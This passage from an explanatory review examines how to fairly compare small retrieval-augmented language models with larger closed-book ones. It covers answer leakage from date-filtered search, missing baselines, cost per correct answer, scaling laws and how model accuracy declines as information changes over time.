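In July, the assistant with retrieval can read the new policy page and the large closed-book model cannot. If the assistant scores higher, the reason may be the new page rather than retrieval itself. Researchers can separate the two effects by running retrieval with both a frozen and an updated collection. Suppose the small model scores 45% closed-book, 50% with the frozen collection and 62% with the updated one (again, these numbers are invented). Of the 17 points gained, 5 come from retrieval itself and 12 from the new text. Researchers can also give the large model the new text directly, by putting the page in its prompt or training the model further on it.

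The shop should count all 17 points, since easy updating is the main reason to use retrieval. But the 12 points are not evidence that retrieval would beat a larger model that had also seen the new page.

Differences in training are harder to remove, because few developers release models that differ only in size. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested three sizes of one model family with passages that contained the answer and sorted the failures by type. Refusals made up 20% of failures for the smallest model, 7% for the middle one and 24% for the largest. Pandey suspects that differences in the final stage of training, rather than size, explain this pattern.

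A fair comparison changes only the factor under study. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this for the date of the training data. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model with the same procedure and equal amounts of user prompts, changing only which prompts were used. One comparison was between a copy trained on prompts up to month 3 and a copy trained on prompts up to month 7. On prompts from month 7, a judge model preferred the later copy's answer 53% of the time and called 15% a tie. A study of size could likewise hold the data and dates constant and change only the number of parameters.

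### Cost per correct answer

A small model with retrieval may cost more to run than it first appears. One simple measure is the shop's total monthly spending divided by the number of correct answers. Suppose the small model, with its search and longer prompts, costs $3 per 1,000 requests, plus $300 a month to store and update the index, while the large closed-book model costs $6 per 1,000 requests. With the invented accuracies after the change, 62% for the small model and 58% for the large one, the costs are as follows.

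| Requests a month | Small with retrieval, per correct answer | Large closed-book, per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.45 cents | 1.03 cents |
| 500,000 | 0.58 cents | 1.03 cents |

The two systems cost the same at about 88,000 requests a month. A developer who trains the large model instead of renting it would have to add the cost of training, which also falls per answer as use grows.

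Ren and Zhang report a similar figure, cost per success, for agents that can trust a stored result, check it, or solve the task again. However, cost per correct answer includes the money spent producing wrong answers but not the losses they cause. If a wrong refusal loses a customer, a cheap system that makes many errors can score well and still be a bad choice. The shop could add the expected cost of errors, or set a fixed budget and see which system is most accurate within it.

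### Answers that leak from the future

Tests of real changes usually use questions about the past, because waiting for new events takes months, but the answers can leak to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, and search is one of the worst. Search engines let users exclude results from after a given date, but site owners often update a page without changing its date, and the page for an old article may link to current news.

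El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how often such leaks occur. For about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they searched for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41% it returned a page that revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One of the pages was a missile database first published in 2017 that its editors updated until 2023.

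El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Documents given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
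| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong leaks | 0.108 |

Clean retrieval gave almost no benefit here, but a study that relied on the date filter could have reported a large one. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the search had found a page with the answer for all 93 questions here.

Search rankings can reveal later events even when pages that mention those events are deleted. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because of the attention it received during the pandemic. They suggest searching only sources with reliable dates and ranking results either by the words they share with the query or with an older embedding model. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies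 of the web. Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, limits its search to articles published before a set date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet, but researchers must then wait for the results.

A closed-book model can also have an unfair advantage if its training text includes the outcome. Larger models memorise more, so this leak would tend to favour them. Stated knowledge cutoffs offer limited protection because, as Karger and colleagues point out, developers may add later information in the final stages of training. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Biden and Xi that November. It answered that it had no information about the meeting, but gave the date and place when they changed the cutoff in the prompt to November.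 Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since the press had discussed the plan in October. Testing on events after the model's release date is safer, provided that nobody has since added news to its standing instructions.

If only older events are available, researchers can mask names and dates, for example by writing "Company A" and "year 3" in both the question and the retrieved material. A famous event may still be identifiable from the figures, so they should also test whether the model can guess the masked names and dates. Masking also prevents the model from using legitimate background knowledge, which is much of what a larger model offers, so researchers should report results with and without masking.

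### Missing baselines

A study that only compares one retriever with another cannot show that either is better than none. Pandey's experiment illustrates the risk. It first ran each model closed-book and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly and those it did not. The overall effect of retrieval is then

change in accuracy = p_unknown · Δ_unknown + p_known · Δ_known

where each p is the share of questions in a group and each Δ is the change in accuracy on that group. A model with 7 billion parameters knew 18.5% of the answers. Ordinary search raised its accuracy by 8.0 points on the unknown questions and lowered it by 51.2 on the known ones. The overall change was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. With oracle retrieval, it was 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or about +4 points. Without the closed-book run, one would see only that better search gives better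 answers and would miss that ordinary search made the model worse.

Even with oracle retrieval, which puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the model got only 14.6% of the unknown questions right, so most of the failures were in reading the passage, not in search. These figures are probably somewhat too pessimistic. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and more lenient marking would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Some of the "known" answers may also have been lucky guesses, which would exaggerate the loss on that group but not the overall change.

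### One market window is one draw

Financial markets suit tests of retrieved cases because they change constantly and give clear results. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in live markets with simulated money for 30 days, with and without a memory of past decisions. The comparison is well matched but covers only one month. During that month, pairs of models with memory swapped places in the ranking by return 19 times, so a different end date could have changed the order.

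Adding more decisions within the same month has limited value, because the same market movements affect many of them. The agents acted every four hours, which makes about 180 rounds. If the results of any two rounds had a correlation of 0.1, the average over 180 rounds would be about as precise as an average over 10 independent ones (180 ÷ (1 + 179 × 0.1)). Running both systems in the same market cancels some of the luck they share, but one system may still benefit more from that month's conditions. For example, a memory full of cases in which buying after a fall was profitable will look useful for as long as prices keep recovering.

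Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several non-overlapping periods. Researchers should change both the forecaster's start date and the outcome dates, so that no single election or crash affects every period. A similar principle applies to rule changes. Roth and colleagues advise calculating uncertainty at the level at which the change was assigned. A thousand requests under the shop's new refund limit are observations of one rule change, so a claim about rule changes in general requires many different rules.

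## How much model size is retrieval worth when the data do not change?

Most studies that vary both model size and retrieval use questions with fixed answers, so they measure how accurate a model is rather than how much its accuracy declines when the data change. They show how model size trades off against retrieval, such as how large a closed-book model must be to match a smaller one with retrieval, or how many extra documents make up for a smaller model. The shop needs to know this even in a year when its rules stay the same.

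### The first exchange rates

Borgeaud and colleagues' RETRO system splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in the store, and extra layers process them while the model predicts the next chunk. Borgeaud and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved predictions by roughly the same amount at every size. On some datasets, the improvement was comparable to using ten times as many parameters.

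RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text better than two much larger closed-book models, Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion), on most test sets in the Pile, a varied collection of text. Those models came from other projects, so they differ from RETRO in more than size. RETRO's own closed-book counterpart, with 7 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison. RETRO predicted text better than this counterpart on most of the Pile, but not on mathematics problems or chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, where the retrieved passages probably didn't help. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, RETRO got 45.5% exactly right, compared with 30.4% for the closed-book counterpart.

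Some of RETRO's advantage comes from copying. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, a closed-book model had a perplexity of 22.96. Retrieval from Wikipedia reduced this to 18.97, and retrieval from the full store reduced it to 3.92, partly because the full store contained text that overlapped with the test articles. To limit the effect of overlap, Borgeaud and colleagues also ran an evaluation using only chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest stored passage. Retrieval still helped, and they concluded that overlap explains only a modest fraction of the gains.

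RETRO needed a special architecture and a private store. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) instead built a public store of 1.4 trillion tokens and put the best three passages in the prompt of an ordinary model (*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*). The table shows the scores of Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Closed-book | With retrieval |
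|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 36.6 | 39.4 |

On the first two tests, Llama-2 7B with retrieval beat Llama-2 13B without it, even when the smaller model had less than a tenth of the store. On the two exam tests, retrieval did not make up for the smaller size. Shao and colleagues suspect that the exam questions require more reasoning and that the store lacked the right textbooks and medical papers.

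They also compared systems at equal training compute, including the compute used to build the store, and the systems with retrieval did better. This is because adding a token to the store takes far less compute than training on it. As a rough estimate, embedding a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter of the retriever, while training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the language model. For a 177-million-parameter retriever and a 7-billion-parameter language model, that is 0.35 billion operations to store a token and 42 billion to train on it, or about 120 times as many. However, the comparison leaves out the compute needed to answer questions, which rises with every passage added to the prompt.

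### Trading documents for parameters

A developer who already uses retrieval chooses instead between a larger collection and a larger model. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of twelve collection sizes and five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They split 264 million web pages at random into 12 shards of about 22 million each. For each question, the system retrieved ten pages from the shards in use, cut them into passages and gave the model the best eight. A larger collection therefore improved the passages the model read without increasing their number.

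This table gives F1 scores on Natural Questions. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with an accepted answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 1 shard | 2 shards | 12 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.37 | 29.90 | 35.56 |
| 1.7B | 33.44 | 38.85 | 43.14 |
| 4B | 40.27 | 44.16 | 47.89 |
| 8B | 42.42 | 45.59 | 48.73 |
| 14B | 44.26 | 46.96 | 50.43 |

Ning and colleagues summarise the exchange with a catch-up measure:

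n*(small → large) = the smallest n for which P(n, small) ≥ P(1, large)

P(n, x) is the score of a model of size x with n shards. The 4B model scores 44.16 with two shards and the 8B model scores 42.42 with one, so n*(4B → 8B) is 2. Doubling the collection was therefore worth at least as much as doubling the model size.

But this comparison gives the larger model the smaller collection. When both models use the same collection, the 8B model has the higher F1 score at all twelve collection sizes, on Natural Questions and on both of the other question sets. On Natural Questions, it leads by 45.59 to 44.16 with two shards and by 48.73 to 47.89 with twelve. Its lead there shrinks from 2.2 points with one shard to 0.8 with twelve, so a large collection makes the choice of model matter less.

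Whether the restriction is fair depends on how many resources the extra documents require. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one shard takes about 7 million operations per question, while generating the answer takes 1.7 trillion with the smallest model. If searching takes so little compute, a developer with twelve shards has little reason to give the larger model only one. However, the estimate leaves out building the index, and a large index also needs a lot of memory and storage. A developer who can afford either the index or the larger model, but not both, does face the choice that n* describes.

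The measure also depends on the initial gap between the two models. With one shard, the 0.6B model is 8.1 points behind the 1.7B model and needs six shards to catch up, while the 4B model is only 2.2 points behind the 8B model. From one shard to twelve, the 0.6B model gains the most (10.2 points) and the 14B model the least (6.2), so the low n* of the mid-sized models mostly reflects their small initial gap to the next larger model.

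Finally, a model counts as having caught up if it does so on either F1 or exact match (the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one). The next table compares this rule with a stricter one that requires both, using the published scores.

| Models compared | Natural Questions, either / both | TriviaQA, either / both | WebQuestions, either / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 6 / 7 | 10 / 11 | 9 / never |
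| 1.7B → 4B | 3 / 3 | 7 / 9 | 4 / never |
| 4B → 8B | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / never |
| 8B → 14B | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

"Never" means not within twelve shards. Two of the three failures on WebQuestions are very narrow. The 4B model, for example, misses the exact-match target by about one question out of 2,032. The catch-up points on that test are much less certain than those on the other two.

Most of the benefit comes from having any retrieval at all. Among Natural Questions that a model got wrong closed-book, the first shard let it answer between 16% and 21%, and the second added only 3 to 4 points. Beyond about five shards, Ning and colleagues could no longer reliably distinguish the gain from another shard from chance. They attribute the gains to coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the eight passages contains the answer. Coverage rose with the collection, while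 the models' success at using the covered answers stayed about the same. (Models often fail at that step, as Pandey found even with oracle retrieval.)

These results may also depend on the search method. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports a test where the collection grew about 450-fold while the questions, the model and the relevant documents stayed fixed. An agent that browsed files did best in the smallest collections. Above about 10 million tokens, BM25, an older method that matches words, overtook it, and at full size its lead approached 20 points. Retrieval could therefore be worth a different amount of model size for a shop with a few hundred passages than for a web-scale collection.

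### A scaling law with three variables

The Qwen3 models may differ slightly in their training as well as their size. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They drew the store from the same body of text, usually from parts that the model had not seen in training. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used:

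L(N, D, R) = L₀ + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, all in billions. L is the model's perplexity on the right answer, so lower is better.

The first three terms describe a closed-book model. L₀ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited size and training, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. The last term is the gain from retrieval, scaled by C. The factor N^(−δ) makes the gain depend on model size. If δ is positive, larger models gain less. The next factor makes the gain depend on the number of training tokens per parameter, and equals 1 when that number is ten. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large store adds about the same amount to the gain.

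On seven of the nine question sets, Singh and colleagues found that smaller models and less-trained models gained more. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604. The gain of a 3-billion-parameter model relative to that of a 1-billion-parameter model is therefore

3^(−0.604) ≈ 0.52

or about 52%, if the store and the number of training tokens per parameter stay the same. That second condition means that the larger model also trains on three times as much text. If both models train on the same text instead, the larger one has a third as many tokens per parameter. With ζ = 0.258, this multiplies the ratio by 3^0.258, or 1.33, so the larger model keeps about 68% of the smaller one's gain.

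Extending the formula much further would be risky. At 100 billion parameters it predicts a gain only 6% of that at 1 billion, but no model in the study had more than 3 billion. Within the study's range, the formula was fairly accurate. When Singh and colleagues left out one model size and predicted its results from the others, the average error was 5% to 8% for every size except the smallest, for which it was 33%. Letting the gain vary with size and training improved the predictions only modestly, with an average error of 6.3% compared with 7.0% for a formula that gives every model the same gain.

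A small store gave most of the gain from retrieval. Stores went up to 20 tokens per model parameter, but a store with one token per parameter, such as a billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed with any store. The fitted formula also predicts little extra gain from larger stores. Its parameter η reached its upper limit of 1 million on every question set, and at that value, going from 1 billion to 20 billion stored tokens increases the gain by only 22%. Because η hit the limit, we cannot tell from the data how small a store could be before it stopped helping.

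These stores sometimes took a lot of computation to build. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, about 45 times the size of the retriever in the study by Shao and colleagues. Building the largest store took about 12 times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as training the 3-billion-parameter one. For a small model, retrieval can therefore be the option that needs more computation, at least until a developer uses the same store for several models.

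### New information or better access?

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) lists three possible reasons for a gain from retrieval. The store may contain information that was not in the training text, it may make information from the training text easier to use, or the model may benefit from the extra computation of reading the passages.

Singh and colleagues separated the first reason from the other two by filling the store with text that the model had already seen in training. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving this text gave 72% to 92% of the gain that unseen text gave. The models had been trained on the relevant text but could not reliably recall it, so putting it in the prompt helped. Unseen text added the most for models with little training.

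In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when a Llama 3.1 model retrieved from a store that probably overlapped heavily with its training text. With retrieval and re-ranking, its MMLU score rose as much as they would expect from 3.56 times the training compute. Adding other techniques, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common one, raised the multiplier to at least 11. Emadi points out that such multipliers compare points on a training curve and are not savings in money. A developer would still pay for the search and the longer prompts.

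### Why small models gain in likelihood and large ones in accuracy

The scaling law above uses perplexity, which depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Accuracy also depends on the wrong answers, because the right one must get a higher probability than all of them. When Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on all six, meaning that larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval.

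An invented example shows how both results can be true. Each model rates one right and one wrong answer, before and after retrieval.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, closed-book | 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| Small with retrieval | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Large, closed-book | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Large with retrieval | 30% | 20% | 60% |

Retrieval makes the right answer ten times as likely for the small model but only 1.5 times as likely for the large one. Yet the small model still gives the wrong answer, while the large model's answer changes from wrong to right.

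A passage on the right topic can make every plausible answer look better, so the small model's wrong answer also becomes more likely. This probably explains part of the study's result. Singh and colleagues inspected some of the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic without containing the answer. They also found that the reversal already appeared when they measured the right answer's share among the options, before counting which option won. This suggests that the cause is how models weigh competing answers rather than the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy.

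Emadi notes that whether retrieval helps large models more depends on whether they are scored by accuracy or likelihood. The shop either grants or refuses a refund, so accuracy matters more to it than likelihood. On accuracy, the multiple-choice results support combining retrieval with a larger model.

But other evidence suggests that retrieval helps smaller models more. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, adding shards raised the F1 scores of small models the most. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports a similar pattern for more recent models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, the smaller model, from 34.7 to between 48 and 50, depending on the search system. The larger GPT-5.4 did not improve significantly.

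One possible explanation for all these results is that very small models cannot use a retrieved passage well, while very large ones can often answer without it. Retrieval would then improve accuracy most at some intermediate size, which would depend on how obscure the questions are. The largest model that Singh and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters, may be below that size, and GPT-5.4 may be well above it. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested the whole range of sizes with the same training recipe.

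How well retrieval substitutes for size also depends on the task. Shao and colleagues found that Pythia models, which had less and poorer training text than the newer OLMo models, followed much the same curve on trivia questions once both had retrieval. On the exam questions, Pythia stayed close to random guessing even with 12 billion parameters, with or without retrieval. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) similarly reports that small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones on questions they could answer by citing papers, but that size remained important for complex reasoning. For the shop, retrieval may substitute well for size when a customer asks what the refund limit is, but poorly when a request combines several complications.

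### Spending more on each answer

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers. In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models more documents, more worked examples and several rounds of prompting. When they divided the computation among these in the best way, performance rose almost linearly with the total computation, with gains of up to 58.9% over standard RAG. A small model that does one quick search may therefore perform far below what it could achieve with more computation.

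Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Scaling Law for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, varied the size of the retriever, the size of the generator, the number of documents and the length of the prompt. Increasing each one helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and very long prompts could reduce accuracy. Under a tight time limit, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the retriever. Here "retriever size" means the parameters of the search model, and the collection was always Wikipedia, so this finding does not contradict the results on collection size. The evidence is rather weak for present systems because the generators were from older families, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the advice on dividing the time relied on fitted formulas and a simple model of how long each step takes.

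### What fixed answers leave out

One of RETRO's tests comes closer to measuring the effect of changing data. Borgeaud and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the store was complete, and removed new articles that strongly overlapped with the training text. Retrieval improved predictions of these articles at every model size, so an old store can help models predict new text. But the test measured predictions of whole articles, and most of the words in them do not depend on recent events. It therefore shows little about how the models would handle a fact that had changed.

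The question-answering tests can penalise up-to-date information. The accepted answers in Natural Questions come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so if a question asks who holds an office and the holder has changed since then, the current name counts as wrong. Shao and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B with two Wikipedia stores, and it scored 34.6 with a copy from 2018 and 33.8 with one from 2022. The difference may be due to chance or to how the two copies were prepared, but the newer copy's main advantage, its more recent information, could hardly have raised the score.

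The finding that familiar text keeps 72% to 92% of the gain also has limited relevance after a change. The unseen text in that experiment came from the same body of web pages as the training text, so it was new to the model but no more recent. After the shop's June rule change, easier access to the training text would only help the assistant recall the old 30-day limit. Everything that matters for a request on day 45 would have to come from the new policy page, whose value could be much greater than the 8% to 28% that unseen text contributed in the experiment.

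Adding shards could help less after a rule change than before it, or do harm. In a test with fixed answers, extra pages make it more likely that one of them contains the accepted answer. After a rule change, they also add copies of the old rule, which a search that ignores dates may return first.

We therefore cannot assume that an exchange rate measured before a change still holds afterward. Suppose a large closed-book model and a small model with retrieval each get 70% of requests right in May, where every decision is either a refund or a refusal. In June, the right decision changes for a fifth of requests, on which both systems had also been 70% accurate. If the large model keeps deciding as before, its right answers on those requests become wrong and its wrong ones become right, so its accuracy on them falls to 30% and its overall accuracy falls to 62% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). The small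 model stays at 70% if someone updates the store and the model follows it, but also drops to 62% if nobody updates the store.

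## Do larger models, or models given newer documents, decline less over time?

Some data change gradually, as people change jobs, companies release products and new words come into use. In tests of such changes, larger models usually start out performing better but decline about as fast as smaller ones. Giving models newer documents often raises their accuracy, but in the largest test of this approach, most models still declined over time, even when the prompt included the article containing the answer.

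### An early test of size

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity can rise from month to month simply because the articles get longer, so the researchers also trained an up-to-date model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019, and measured how much worse the stale model performed.

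| Test text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, stale model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The difference grew over the two years. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

These models had 287 million parameters. Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a stale model with 448 million, about 60% more. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the small stale model's, but its rate of decline was not significantly different. By late 2019, the small up-to-date model beat the larger stale one on both news collections. On the larger collection, for example, a 5.5% improvement would reduce the small stale model's perplexity from 21.33 to about 20.2, still well above the up-to-date model's 18.38.

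Both models are tiny by present standards and similar in size. The experiment is good evidence that two years of newer text can outweigh a 60% increase in model size, but weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase.

### Larger models since then

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well many open models predicted text from different months. On new Wikipedia articles, larger models got worse faster, with a correlation of 0.504 between size and the rate of decline. On BBC news, size mattered less. The news result is more informative because about 98% of the sampled Wikipedia passages were about historical matters, however recently they were written.

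Models also answered questions from a public forecasting site. The table compares how two pairs of related models did on questions from before each model's release and on questions from July and August 2024.

| Model | Before release | July–August 2024 | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 24% | 3 | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 34% | 18 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
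| GPT-4o | 62% | 39% | 23 | 37% |

In both pairs, the larger model lost more points of accuracy but remained at least 10 points ahead. Llama 2 7B started with low accuracy, so it had few points to lose. GPT-4o lost a smaller share of its correct answers than GPT-4o mini, so whether size made the decline worse depends on whether the decline is measured in points or as a share of correct answers.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests three sizes of Qwen3.5 trained on the same text. Its questions are about Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers can call. A library's maintainers add, remove and alter functions in each new version, and the functions that stay the same can serve as a control group.

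| Qwen3.5 model | Score on stable functions | Score on changing functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| 122 billion | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| 397 billion | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Scores on changing functions fell by almost the same amount for all three model sizes between the oldest library version and the newest, while scores on stable functions stayed nearly flat. An elevenfold increase in model size raised the average score on changing functions by 14 points but did not slow the decline.

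A later knowledge cutoff did not remove the decline either. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs after the release of every library version in the test, but their scores on changing functions still fell further behind in the newest versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how little code people had written with those versions by the time of training. A recent fact can thus appear in the training text too rarely for the model to learn it well.

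Extended reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.1 only slightly. Without it, the model's gap between stable and changing functions in one library grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest. With it, the gap grew from 5.2 to 21.7.

Larger models may still be better at declining questions they cannot answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that smaller models were less likely to refuse questions about events after their training cutoff, and so more likely to invent answers. The shop would usually prefer a refusal to a confident mistake, because a refusal lets an employee take over.

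### Models trained on successive years

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training date by holding size constant. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models with 411 million parameters on web text from each year, using three collections that together cover 2013 to 2025. They then calculated the excess loss

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

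where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) Subtracting L(t, t), the loss of the model trained on the test year itself, corrects for some years' text being harder to predict.

Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This is good evidence that models go out of date and that harder test text does not fully explain the decline.

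The accuracy of a single model over time is harder to interpret, because the same model can appear to improve or decline depending on the test. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both did better on later questions in a news test covering 2007 to 2020, but worse on later questions in a test of which papers a scientific article cites, covering 2012 to 2025.

### Daily Oracle: five years of news questions

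Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used their Daily Oracle benchmark to test the effects of time and retrieval on language models. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they selected six news articles and had a language model write questions about what each one reported. One question asks what the starting price of the Google Pixel 8a will be as of May 2024. Filtering left 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions.

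Every question is phrased as a forecast, but it tests memory rather than forecasting when a model's training text extends past the event.

Dai and colleagues first tested eight models closed-book. From the beginning to the end of the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, a relative decline of 21.55%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, a relative decline of 11.33%. Random guessing would get 50% of the true/false questions right and 25% of the multiple-choice ones.

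The table shows yearly accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for four of the models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

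Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 15 points and GPT-4 lost 19, while the two small models lost about 5 each. But Claude and GPT-4 remained the most accurate of the eight models in 2024.

Refusals explain part of the average decline on true/false questions. Two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, refused roughly 10% to 30% of these questions, and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. Between 2020 and 2024, the average yearly accuracy of all eight models fell by 11.9 points, compared with 9.5 points when those two are excluded.

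### What newer articles changed

In the second part of the experiment, a word-matching search selected five news articles for each question, and the prompt included up to 512 words of each. To limit leakage, the search covered only articles published before the source article. Some runs also excluded articles published after a fixed date, such as September 2021, to imitate a collection that nobody updates. In the last condition, the models received the source article itself (oracle retrieval).

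Newer articles generally raised accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B did better when its article collection ended at a later date, and its accuracy dropped soon after each collection stopped growing. Part of the benefit was that it answered more often. It refused 14% to 28% of questions closed-book, 3% to 15% with search, and 0.5% to 4.2% with the source article.

Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with retrieval than without it when the newest articles it could retrieve were older than its knowledge cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieval. Dai and colleagues suggest that Claude already knew a lot about the events and that irrelevant or confusing articles misled it.

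The decline persisted at every search date. With the source article in the prompt, accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the size of the decline under each condition, so we cannot calculate how much, if at all, retrieval slowed it. The evidence that newer articles raise accuracy is clearer than the evidence that they slow its decline.

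### Outdated models or harder questions?

Accuracy declines even when the answer is in the prompt. Dai and colleagues think this is because the models' internal representations are out of date, meaning that a model trained on older text has more trouble understanding newer text. If so, better search alone could not eliminate the decline.

Some aspects of a model's sense of time are hard to change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the year that models state when asked with the year implied by their choice of verb tense. Fine-tuning easily changed the stated year, but it moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. This does not show whether an outdated sense of the year makes models misread news articles.

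Lazaridou and colleagues found no improvement in reading comprehension from training on newer text. They asked two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009 and included the articles in the prompt. The model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1. But their training data differed by only one year of text and neither model was very good at the task, so the test could have missed a small effect.

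Later questions may instead be harder. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, although their cutoffs differed. This could be because the questions changed, or because many training collections tend to contain more text from before that date. Dai and colleagues prefer the second explanation.

The models that wrote and filtered the questions were also replaced after September 2024. Four people who checked a sample of 60 questions agreed little more than chance would produce on which ones someone could have answered before the article came out (0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the share of questions answerable in advance changed over the years, the difficulty would have changed too.

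The way questions are written can determine whether a test shows a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written about scientific papers, but a decline appeared on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same papers.

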